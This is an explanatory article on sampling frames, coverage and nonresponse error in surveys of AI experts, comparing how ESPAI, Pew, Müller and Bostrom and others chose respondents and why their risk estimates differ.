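# Who counts as an expert in AI safety surveys: sampling frames and the inclusion of industry researchers

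## What is a sampling frame, and how can it mislead?

In expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI), organisers typically ask people who work in the field when machines will match human abilities, how fast progress will be and how likely a catastrophe is. Nobody can yet measure these things directly, so readers often treat the answers as what "the experts" believe. How well the answers represent expert opinion depends heavily on which experts the organisers managed to ask.

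One widely quoted figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2024 round, published in September 2026, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, according to Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian business news site. Because the median is the middle answer, about half the respondents gave 10% or more.

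The Hungarian article's teaser attributes the view to half of "AI researchers", although the article itself warns that the sample does not represent all AI experts. AI Impacts' own summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the respondents more narrowly, as researchers who had published at top AI venues. Most people would consider an engineer who trains models at OpenAI but publishes nothing to be an AI researcher, yet AI Impacts had no way to invite that engineer.

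### From the population to the answers

Survey statisticians deal with this problem by distinguishing four groups. The *target population* is everyone whose views the survey claims to describe. The *sampling frame* is the list, or the rule for making a list, from which the organisers invite people. The *sample* is the people they invite, and the *respondents* are those who answer. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), a paper on software for correcting skewed survey data, traces how error enters at each step from one group to the next.

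Coverage error is a mismatch between the population and the frame. Most of it is undercoverage, where people in the population are missing from the list. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Coverage error* also includes the opposite fault, where the list contains people who do not belong. ESPAI 2024 had both. Its frame was people who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals, which leaves out everyone who published only elsewhere or not at all. It also included people whom AI Impacts had invited by mistake, and removing them cut the number of responses from 2,052 to 1,580.

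Sampling error arises because a random draw from the frame can pick an unusual set of people. A poll's "margin of error" describes this error, which shrinks as the sample grows. As Sarig and colleagues point out, it disappears if the organisers invite the whole frame. AI Impacts wrote to every author whose address it could find, so sampling error is a minor worry in ESPAI. A narrow margin of error around its results would therefore give little reason to trust them.

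Nonresponse error arises when the people in the sample who reply differ from those who do not. Measurement error arises when a question fails to capture what the organisers wanted to know, and it would remain even if every member of the population answered.

Coverage error is distinctive because inviting more people from the list, or persuading more of them to answer, does not reduce it. *Methodological Background* (2013) quotes a 1989 definition by the survey methodologist Robert Groves, who observed that people missing from the list can never be measured, even if the organisers attempt a complete census of everyone on it. Statisticians can sometimes correct part of the error afterwards by weighting, or counting some respondents more than others, but they need outside information about the whole population to do so. Sarig and colleagues warn that a large gap in the frame may be impossible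 to correct.

### How large the error can be

Coverage error does harm only when the people missing from the frame would have answered differently from the people on it. The harm is then called coverage bias, and a short identity gives its size:

frame mean − population mean = missing share × (frame mean − missing group's mean)

If *m* is the share of the population missing from the frame, *C* is the mean answer of those on it, and *M* is the mean answer of those missing, then the population mean is (1 − *m*)*C* + *mM*. Subtracting this from *C* leaves *m*(*C* − *M*).

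Suppose a frame omits 20% of a population, and 40% of the people on the frame agree with a statement, compared with 60% of those missing from it. The true figure is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44%, but the survey yields 40%. The identity gives the same 4-point underestimate, 0.2 × (40 − 60) = −4. This error doesn't depend on how many people answer, so the survey would still be 4 points low if the frame listed a million people and all of them responded.

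The bias from leaving people out of a sampling frame depends on how many are missing and how much their views differ from everyone else's. If their views are the same, the bias is zero however many are missing. If their views are very different but they make up 1% of the population, leaving them out can shift a percentage by at most one point. A critic who says a survey's result is biased because it missed an important group therefore has to show that the group is large enough, and different enough, to move the result.

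Uruguay's 2023 census is an example without any sampling, since officials tried to count everybody. Ferreira and Goyeneche (2026), in *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample*, report that the census missed an estimated 10.3% of the population. In the capital, Montevideo, it missed about 18% of people in the poorest areas and about 3% in the richest. The people it reached were older and better off than the country as a whole, so statistics computed from their answers alone were skewed in the same direction.

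A large sample can make matters worse by giving false confidence. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited from a random sample of postal addresses, was off by about 4 points. At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

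Bradley and colleagues explain this with a second formula, which covers bias from every source at once, nonresponse included:

error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* the number of respondents, σ the spread of opinion, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. For some 255 million American adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of only about 0.01 is enough to produce the 17-point error. Expert surveys have an advantage here because their populations are small. Nobody knows the real *N* for AI researchers, but if it were 100,000, to take a number purely for illustration, 1,580 responses would bring the square root down to about 8, and the same correlation would produce an error of roughly 4 points.

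The coverage identity holds for means and percentages but not for medians, such as the 10% figure. A median can stay the same when the mean moves, or change sharply when a few people join the group. The identity can still be applied to the share of people at or above the median. Portfolio.hu reports that 51% of respondents across three versions of the ESPAI 2024 question gave at least 10%. If the frame had missed just 5% of the population, and all of those people would have answered below 10%, the share would fall to about 48% and the median would drop below 10%. If they would all have answered above 10%, the share would rise to about 53%. A small coverage gap could therefore overturn the claim that half of researchers give at least 10%, but would barely affect the claim that a large part of them do.

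### Nonresponse and wording

Errors blamed on a sampling frame can come from nonresponse instead. The usual example of a bad frame is the 1936 poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*, which mailed 10 million people and predicted from about 2.4 million replies that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won with 62% of the vote. The magazine had drawn its names from its own readers, telephone lists and club memberships, which left out many poorer voters. But according to Sarig and colleagues, later research attributes most of the error to nonresponse, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to return their ballots.

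The same arithmetic applies to nonresponse, with the people who did not reply as the missing group. That group is very large in AI surveys. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations in the 2024 round and got responses to about 10% of them. With 90% of the sample missing, a 5-point difference between respondents and nonrespondents would bias a percentage by 4.5 points. This is more than the bias from the 20% coverage gap in the example above, where the two groups differed by 20 points, so nonresponse deserves at least as much concern as gaps in the list.

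Organisers can do something about nonresponse, however. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, describes paying respondents, sending many reminders and keeping the topic of risk out of the invitation, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to take part. In 2023 the team also looked up demographic details of people who had not replied and compared them with those who had. All of this depends on having a list, which gives organisers the name of anyone who ignores an email and usually leads them to a public record. They have no such information about people they never listed. This may partly explain why researchers have worked hard on nonresponse and wording but given coverage much less attention, as Eckman and Kreuter observe of large face-to-face surveys. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) concludes that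 nobody can separate coverage and nonresponse errors when a survey has no frame, as when people find it through an open web link.

Question wording can affect a survey's results more than its sampling frame does. In 2024, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. When the same survey asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, the 50% date was 2098. Many readers would take the two questions to be nearly the same, yet the answers were 56 years apart, and a better sampling frame would not have closed that gap.

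Comparisons between surveys usually mix all these effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer near 50% to a version of the ESPAI extinction question, compared with 5% in ESPAI 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference. But the organisers had also changed the question's wording and offered ranges instead of letting people give any number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, so the tenfold gap cannot be attributed to any one of these factors.

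### Why AI experts have no register

For many populations, statisticians have a good sampling frame, if not a perfect one. Doctors need a licence, so a licensing body has a list of them, and electoral rolls list voters. When there is no list of names, statisticians can often use addresses instead. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recruits its panel of US adults from a random sample of homes, then adjusts the results to match the known makeup of the population.

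AI experts need no licence, and no authority counts them, so when Pew Research Center surveyed them alongside the public, it had to build its own list from conference programmes. Pew researcher Brian Kennedy said in the organisation's *Q&A* that the results did not represent all AI experts. There is "no definitive source of the makeup of AI experts", he explained, so Pew could not be sure that its sample included every part of the group in the right proportion. Pew left the expert results unweighted and described them as representing only the people who responded.

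To measure coverage, a statistician needs a second, independent count. The Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* describes dividing a survey's estimate for a group by an independent estimate of the same group. Uruguay's officials knew that they had missed 10.3% of the population because they ran a separate survey. For AI experts no independent count exists, so both terms on the right-hand side of the coverage identity are unknown: the share of experts who are missing and what those experts think.

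There is also no agreement on who would belong on a perfect list. Pew counted people who study the ethics and business of AI, while ESPAI's venues are mostly technical. An organiser can avoid this problem by claiming to describe only the people in the frame, such as "authors at these six venues in 2023". The population and the list are then the same, so there is almost no coverage error. The error returns when someone shortens the phrase to "AI experts", as headline writers do.

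### Lab staff, industry researchers and AI safety researchers

Loose labels hide coverage problems even in careful surveys, and two of them cause particular trouble here.

The category "industry" can mislead because it is so broad. An *industry researcher* is anyone who does AI research at a company, whether that company makes chips, drugs or cars. *Lab staff* are the people employed at a *frontier lab*, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are a small part of industry, and some of them do no research. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 25% of respondents from the AI industry would let AI companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Because industry is reported as a single group, readers cannot tell how much lab staff contributed to that difference.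 In 2023, AI Impacts found that both industry and academic respondents gave a median risk of at least 5%, but this doesn't show what lab staff thought.

The distinction may matter. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at frontier labs and universities, and found the academics more sceptical that AI could set off explosive growth by automating its own development. Interviews with 25 selected people can't provide an estimate for either group, but they make it unsafe to assume that the difference term in the identity is zero.

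The label "AI researcher" is also loose. Most AI researchers work on making systems more capable or more useful, while AI safety researchers, who work on preventing those systems from causing serious harm, are a minority in surveys of published authors. Only 10.3% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and AI Impacts treats this share as a rough upper limit for the safety community. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Safety researchers know the arguments better, but their answers are not necessarily better, since many of them presumably chose the field because they already found those arguments convincing.

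In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, wrote that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was greater than 10%. The ESPAI 2024 results came out the same month. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) discussed Hubinger's number, which resembles the ESPAI median but differs in who answered and what they were asked. Hubinger's figure is one person's estimate, from someone who is both lab staff and a safety researcher, and it covers only extinction within ten years. The ESPAI figure is the median answer of a group of published authors, most of them not safety specialists, to a question that also covered permanent disempowerment and set no deadline.

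## How have surveys decided who counts as an AI expert?

There is no register of AI experts, so survey organisers need a rule for deciding whom to invite. Depending on the survey, they have invited conference attendees, members of a professional society, the most cited authors, anyone who had posted a paper online, or people they already knew. Each rule rests on an assumption about what makes someone an expert, and the choice of rule can change the results considerably.

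### Four groups, one questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom used several rules at once to choose experts for an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, they sent the same short questionnaire to four groups, about 550 people in all.

Müller and Bostrom sent their survey to four groups. The first had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. Most of them did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The second group had attended two linked meetings in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. Most of them did technical work, and they wanted the field to return to its original goal of building a general intelligence. The third group was the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which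 admits only published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living AI authors, who were senior and older than the average academic.

Respondents estimated the year by which there would be a 50% chance of machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Then, assuming that such machines would exist, they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was existential catastrophe.

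| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI meetings | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

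The groups roughly agreed on timing, with median dates no more than ten years apart. They disagreed much more about catastrophe, which the AGI group considered four times as likely as the Greek researchers did. Everyone answered the same question within about half a year, so the difference must come from whom Müller and Bostrom invited and who replied. The two technical groups had only 26 and 29 respondents, so their figures could easily be off by a few points, but both gave catastrophe a far lower probability than the two conference groups did.

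The overall figure of 18% therefore depends on how many people from each group answered. People from the AGI meetings made up 20% of those invited but 42% of the responses. If all four groups had replied at the same rate and each group's average answer had stayed the same, the overall mean would have been about 12%. The overall median date of 2040 is also the AGI group's median, while the medians of the other three groups were all 2048 or later.

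The response was uneven because people in the two conference groups had attended events that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, so they knew who was writing to them, while the Greek members received a message through a mailing list. The request also said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have put off people who thought the subject silly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference and a long-standing critic of AI, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire".

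Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether other sceptics had also chosen not to respond. They picked 28 non-respondents, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to answer, but only three did. The two cited authors among them expected human-level machines earlier than their group's median. This goes against the idea that most non-respondents were sceptics, but three people are too few to settle it.

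### Attending a conference or speaking at one

For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) recruited conference attendees in person instead of sampling from a list of names. In the summer of 2018 they approached people at random at two large research conferences in Stockholm, the International Conference on Machine Learning and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and at a smaller event in Prague on human-level AI. They collected 406 email addresses and received 203 responses, 164 of them complete. The 50% response rate leaves out anyone who turned the researchers down in person, so it is not directly comparable with the roughly 10% that many email surveys achieve.

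Recruiting people at an event can reach engineers, executives and founders who do not publish, but it also brings in non-experts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded seven completed responses from their analysis because the respondents worked in jobs such as sales, human resources and journalism.

Whom organisers count as experts can greatly affect a survey's forecast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe an earlier survey by Walsh, which asked two groups of specialists and a group of online readers when computers would match humans. The specialists, most of whom had written conference papers on AI or robotics, gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for a 50% chance. The readers, who had come to an article about a poker-playing program, gave 2039. Including many interested non-specialists in an expert survey could therefore bring its forecast forward by decades.

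Even among specialists, forecasts differed by conference. People at the Prague event expected AI to take over human work sooner than people in Stockholm did, and they were more certain about it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found this for every forecast in the survey, using a statistical model that also accounted for job, region and gender. The Prague event included the annual AGI conference, and Müller and Bostrom had drawn their most worried group from the same conference series six years earlier.

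Older polls fit the same pattern. Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 100 of 123 voters thought that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than 50 years away or would never exist. At an AGI conference in 2009, 21 respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which it must pass for a human in conversation, by about 2040. The questions differed, and passing the Turing test is arguably the easier task. Still, someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible has little reason to attend a conference about building it, so the choice to poll attendees partly determines the result.

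For its survey of US experts, Pew Research Center (2025) gathered the names of authors and speakers from 21 events. The events included NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, meetings on ethics and government, and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit. Pew therefore counted people as experts if their work had earned a place on a conference programme. Its staff identified 8,377 people and found email addresses for 7,933 of them, and 1,013 completed the survey, a response rate of 12%.

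Pew's first 600 invitations, sent in August 2024, produced very few interviews. Pew then waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation, and tested a $25 gift card on half of another 400 people before offering it to everyone.

About half of Pew's 21 events were trade shows or industry summits, yet only 21% of the respondents worked for a private company. Two-thirds worked at a college or university, and 40% were students. This is probably because most of the names came from the largest academic conferences. A big research conference has thousands of authors, whose papers often give their email addresses, while a trade show may have only a few hundred speakers.

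Because Pew left the expert answers unweighted, the makeup of the sample affects its main results. Of the experts Pew surveyed, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, including 63% of men and 36% of women. Men made up 74% of respondents, and with equal numbers of men and women the overall figure would have been about 50%. Pew had deliberately included meetings of groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI. Without them, the sample might have been more male and the result more optimistic.

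### Publishing a paper

Many organisers now use a *publication frame*, a sampling frame of people who have published in chosen journals or conferences. ESPAI limits its frame to a few leading venues. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, used a much less strict criterion. They identified 165,226 people who had written AI papers between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. They emailed a random sample of 99,516 and analysed 4,260 responses.

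A list like this includes people who build AI systems, social scientists who study AI, and scientists from other fields who use it as a tool. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 32 said it did not involve AI at all. O'Donovan and colleagues chose the repository partly because it is popular with researchers at companies and in the public sector, but 77% of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations. That is a larger share than the two-thirds of Pew's respondents who worked at colleges or universities.

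The survey reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those emailed, finished it, and the analysed responses come to 4.3%. Unlike Pew, O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment. Bao and colleagues, whom they cite, got a similar response rate of 8% from a quite different publication frame, the corresponding authors listed on articles in the Web of Science database.

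Organisers who select experts by the same rule can still disagree about what those experts are qualified to answer. ESPAI asks published authors for dates and probabilities, on the assumption that their work gives them some insight into the future. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the idea that researchers have privileged knowledge of the future, and argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. They instead asked respondents about their hopes, worries and responsibilities. Müller and Bostrom were closer to this position than their questions suggest, since they wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions and did not expect well-founded predictions.

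Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* required participants to have either a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or one accepted paper. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed were NeurIPS authors, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts and researchers from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. Field received 111 responses, a response rate of roughly 10%, but the true rate is uncertain because some people may have heard about the survey in other ways.

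The small group of safety researchers in the sample came mostly from the fellowship. Field was part of the same fellowship, so these researchers came largely from the organiser's own circle. A mixed list can include people whom a publication frame would miss, but the organiser decides how many of each kind to include, and that decision partly determines the overall average.

### Picking AI safety experts

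Lists of published authors include few AI safety researchers, so organisers who want their views often choose people by name or survey everyone at a gathering. This produces a *hand-picked sample*, made up of people the organisers invited because they considered them experts.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the field should do about it. McLean looked for a range of opinions and backgrounds, preferred senior people, and considered who was easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early and influential safety organisation, was available. McLean called this a particular problem because many interviewees criticised MIRI and nobody was there to give its side.

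When McLean published a summary online as *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?*, one commenter objected that most of the 17 people in the sample worked for frontier labs, for Open Philanthropy (a major funder of AI safety work), or for its close allies and grantees. The commenter thought these people were generally more optimistic than those at MIRI and other organisations outside that circle. The sample also seemed to the commenter to include too many technical researchers, whom they considered the most hopeful about technical solutions. If the commenter was right, the summary could make the field look more optimistic than it was.

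Another commenter pointed out that McLean had already said the sample might not be representative. A third doubted that "representative" meant much here. A representative sample could give an equal chance to everyone who has ever worked on AI safety, or it could favour people with more influence or people whose judgement the organiser respects. The strength of the objection depends on which of these populations the survey is meant to represent. A sample with many people from the labs and their main funder would represent the whole field poorly, but it might represent the people with the most influence over the field fairly well.

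McLean's interviews are better evidence that disagreements exist than of how common they are. McLean found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the idea that the main danger is AI systems with the wrong goals taking over. Including people from MIRI would probably have widened the range of opinion, so their absence does little to weaken that finding. But each of the 17 interviewees counts for about 6 percentage points, so replacing three or four of them could turn a majority view into a minority one.

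A survey of everyone at an event leaves the choice of experts to whoever sent the invitations. Critics raised this point about a 2026 poll at an invitation-only meeting on existential risk. One argued that the invitations favoured people with a particular outlook, and that attendees had been reading essays promoting it. The poll's organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. Another critic was more concerned that the average answer may not reflect the views of any one camp or of the field's leaders, because a large event brings together several camps and people of very different seniority.

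The overall result in Field's survey depended on the mix of groups sampled. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The overall mean was 3.13, close to neutral, but academics averaged 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample. If academics, industry professionals and safety researchers had each made up a third, the mean would have been 2.80, leaning towards disagreement. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, so their average is very uncertain.

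### Why one survey finds 3% and another finds half

Two surveys from 2024 seem to conflict on how AI researchers view existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues report that only 3% named it as their main worry, and present this as a corrective to the attention it receives. In ESPAI, half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or more. The surveys had different respondents and different questions, and readers can easily mistake the effect of one difference for the effect of the other.

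O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories. With so many categories, no single one was likely to be large, and even the most common worry, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and related worries had their own categories, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). These five categories together cover at most 12% of answers, because one answer could count in more than one category.

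ESPAI's respondents did not have to choose between worries. A person can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about job losses, which may seem nearly certain and much closer. So even if both groups held exactly the same views, ESPAI's result would be compatible with only 3.4% of O'Donovan's respondents naming existential risk as their greatest worry. It would be enough for about one in fifteen of the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance to name it.

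Question wording can produce a gap like this even when the same people answer both kinds of question. In ESPAI's 2023 round, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, deepfakes were the most common concern, troubling 86% of respondents according to DailyAI. Between 38% and 51% of the same group, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

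*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found something similar among 272 experts, who chose their top three concerns for the next five years from a list of 24. No more than 27% chose any one risk. Yet NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts, apparently in the same study, put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe within five years at 10% if safeguards do not improve. The study counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, a much lower threshold than extinction. Depending on which result it used, a headline could say that experts share no great fear or that they see disaster as a real possibility.

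In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Most respondents thought the main dangers were how people would use AI and how its spread would affect society. But 64% also found it very or somewhat plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

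The choice of respondents can also have a large effect. Müller and Bostrom's groups answered the same question, and their average estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from 6% to 24%. The highest estimates came from people who, like the audience at the Harvard event on AI risk, had chosen to attend a meeting on the subject.

The samples in the O'Donovan survey and ESPAI are much more alike, since both consist of published authors. In the O'Donovan survey, about 5% of respondents who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. This suggests that a sample with more people who think AGI is inevitable would produce a somewhat higher figure, though even in that group the figure was far below half.

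Most of the gap between 3% and half therefore seems to come from the questions. The exact share is unknown because neither survey included the other's question. An organiser could measure it by randomly splitting one list of authors into two groups and giving each group one of the questions. The difference between the groups' answers would show the effect of the wording, and repeating the experiment with a second list would show the effect of who was surveyed.

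### The rules side by side

Response rates are a poor guide to which rule is best, partly because organisers calculate them differently. Pew included 444 people whose email addresses it never found when calculating its 12% rate, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted only people who had already agreed to take part. Response rates also don't account for the people each rule leaves out.

| Frame | Survey | What makes someone an expert | Likely to be missed | Response rate |
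|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of specialist meetings | Müller and Bostrom | Interest in the subject | People who think the subject unimportant or confused | 49% and 65% |
| Members of a professional society | Müller and Bostrom | Acceptance by a national body | Non-members and researchers in other countries | 10% |
| Most cited authors | Müller and Bostrom | Influence on past research | Younger researchers and people whose work is secret | 29% |
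| People approached at conferences | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Taking part in the field's events | People who do not attend, or who refuse in person | 50% of those who gave an address; 40% finished |
| Conference authors and speakers | Pew Research Center | A place on the programme | People who neither publish nor speak, and anyone outside the US | 12% |
| Authors of papers posted online | O'Donovan and colleagues | Having contributed to a paper | Company staff who do not publish, and people who publish only in other languages | 7.6% started; 5.3% finished |
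| Mixed list | Field | A year's experience or one accepted paper | People outside the chosen conference and the organiser's contacts | about 10% |
| Hand-picked interviewees | McLean | The organiser's judgement | Camps that the organiser does not know or cannot reach | none reported; 17 interviews |

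## How does a survey of published authors work, and who answers it?

ESPAI's organisers have described their method in unusual detail. In Grace and colleagues' account of the 2023 round, readers can follow a survey of published authors from the selection of names from conference programmes to the calculation of the headline percentage.

### From a conference programme to a percentage

Anyone who had published in one of six venues in 2022 was eligible, regardless of seniority, author position or number of papers. Because most machine-learning research appears at conferences, the team chose five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In its FAQ, AI Impacts places the first three conferences in the top tier for machine learning and describes AAAI and IJCAI as slightly less prestigious but wider in scope.

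The papers yielded about 21,800 names. The team searched for email addresses in the same papers, in other AI papers and elsewhere, and found 20,066, or 92%. Of these, 1,607 failed, which left 18,459 working addresses.

Recipients got an announcement, an invitation and then at least four reminders, all within three weeks in October 2023. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have found out more.

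To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team offered $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those first asked to answer for free. The questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes, at which $50 is equivalent to nearly $190 an hour.

Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, which let the team cover 39 AI tasks in a short survey. The team also randomized the wording of questions about dates. Half the respondents gave the number of years until an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date was 17 years away under the first wording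 and 34 years away under the second. The published date combines the two.

Before analysing the answers, the team removed impossible ones, such as a probability that fell as the deadline moved later. Impossible, incomplete and non-numerical answers together made up less than 8% of the answers about dates. The team kept answers of "never" and counted them as 100 million years.

The headline date is not the typical respondent's date. From each person's three answers, the team fitted a curve *F*(*t*), which gives that person's probability that the event will have happened by year *t*. It then averaged the curves:

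group probability by year *t* = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Suppose three respondents put the chance by 2040 at 90%, 45% and 45%. The average is 60%, so the group's date falls before 2040, although two of the three would choose a later one. The identity for coverage error applies to this average at every date because it is a mean. For the extinction figure, respondents typed in a percentage and the team reported the median.

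### What a fixed rule gains

With this method, the organisers never judge whether a particular person is an expert. Critics can object to the choice of venues, but they cannot say that the organisers picked too many people from one camp, as one critic said of McLean's interviews.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues applied the same rule in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), surveying authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. They sent the survey to 2,652 people in 2019, and 524 took part, a response rate of 20%. As in ESPAI, they asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace and colleagues report that the survey's median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

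Two teams can apply the same rule and get different answers. Opinion may have dipped in 2019 and recovered, but different people also replied to each survey. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a modest change in who answers can move a median from one round number to the next.

Repeating the survey lets researchers track opinion over time. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in that round matched those of 2016 and 2022. But the sampling frame grew from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to six venues. To see whether this mattered, Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the four new venues. The two groups' 50% dates for machines outperforming people at every task differed by about three months. Their dates for the automation of all occupations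 differed by about six years, which is small relative to a forecast more than 90 years away.

That comparison is reassuring about the choice among leading venues. It says nothing about researchers who publish at none of them.

### Four rounds of results

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | NeurIPS and ICML | NeurIPS and ICML, half the authors | Six | Six |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052, of which 1,580 kept |
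| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% date, all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% date, all occupations | late 2130s | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% | not reported |
| Median chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022 the team wrote to only a random half of the authors because it was sharing the list with another survey. In the 2024 round, 23% of the responses came from people invited by mistake. If they replied at the same rate as everyone else, about 15,300 of the 19,874 addresses belonged to eligible authors, whose response rate was also 10%. The answers date from December 2024, so they were more than 18 months old when they were published, as Portfolio.hu notes.

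The largest change in the forecasts came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date for all tasks moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. ChatGPT was released between the two. Each round surveys that year's authors, so a shift can reflect both researchers changing their minds and different researchers answering. Those who entered the field after ChatGPT may have expected faster progress from the start. The stable results across venues are evidence against a large effect from new respondents, but measuring it would require surveying the same people again.

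A small change in the answers raised the median estimate of extinction risk from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on which of three versions of the question they saw. The average, weighted by the number of people who saw each version, was about 47%. In 2024 the share was 51%. This increase of four or five percentage points took the share just past half, and the median moved from 5% to 10% because both are popular round-number answers. The mean answer to the most general version rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

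Respondents also disagreed so widely that no single number describes their views well. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in 2024 a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

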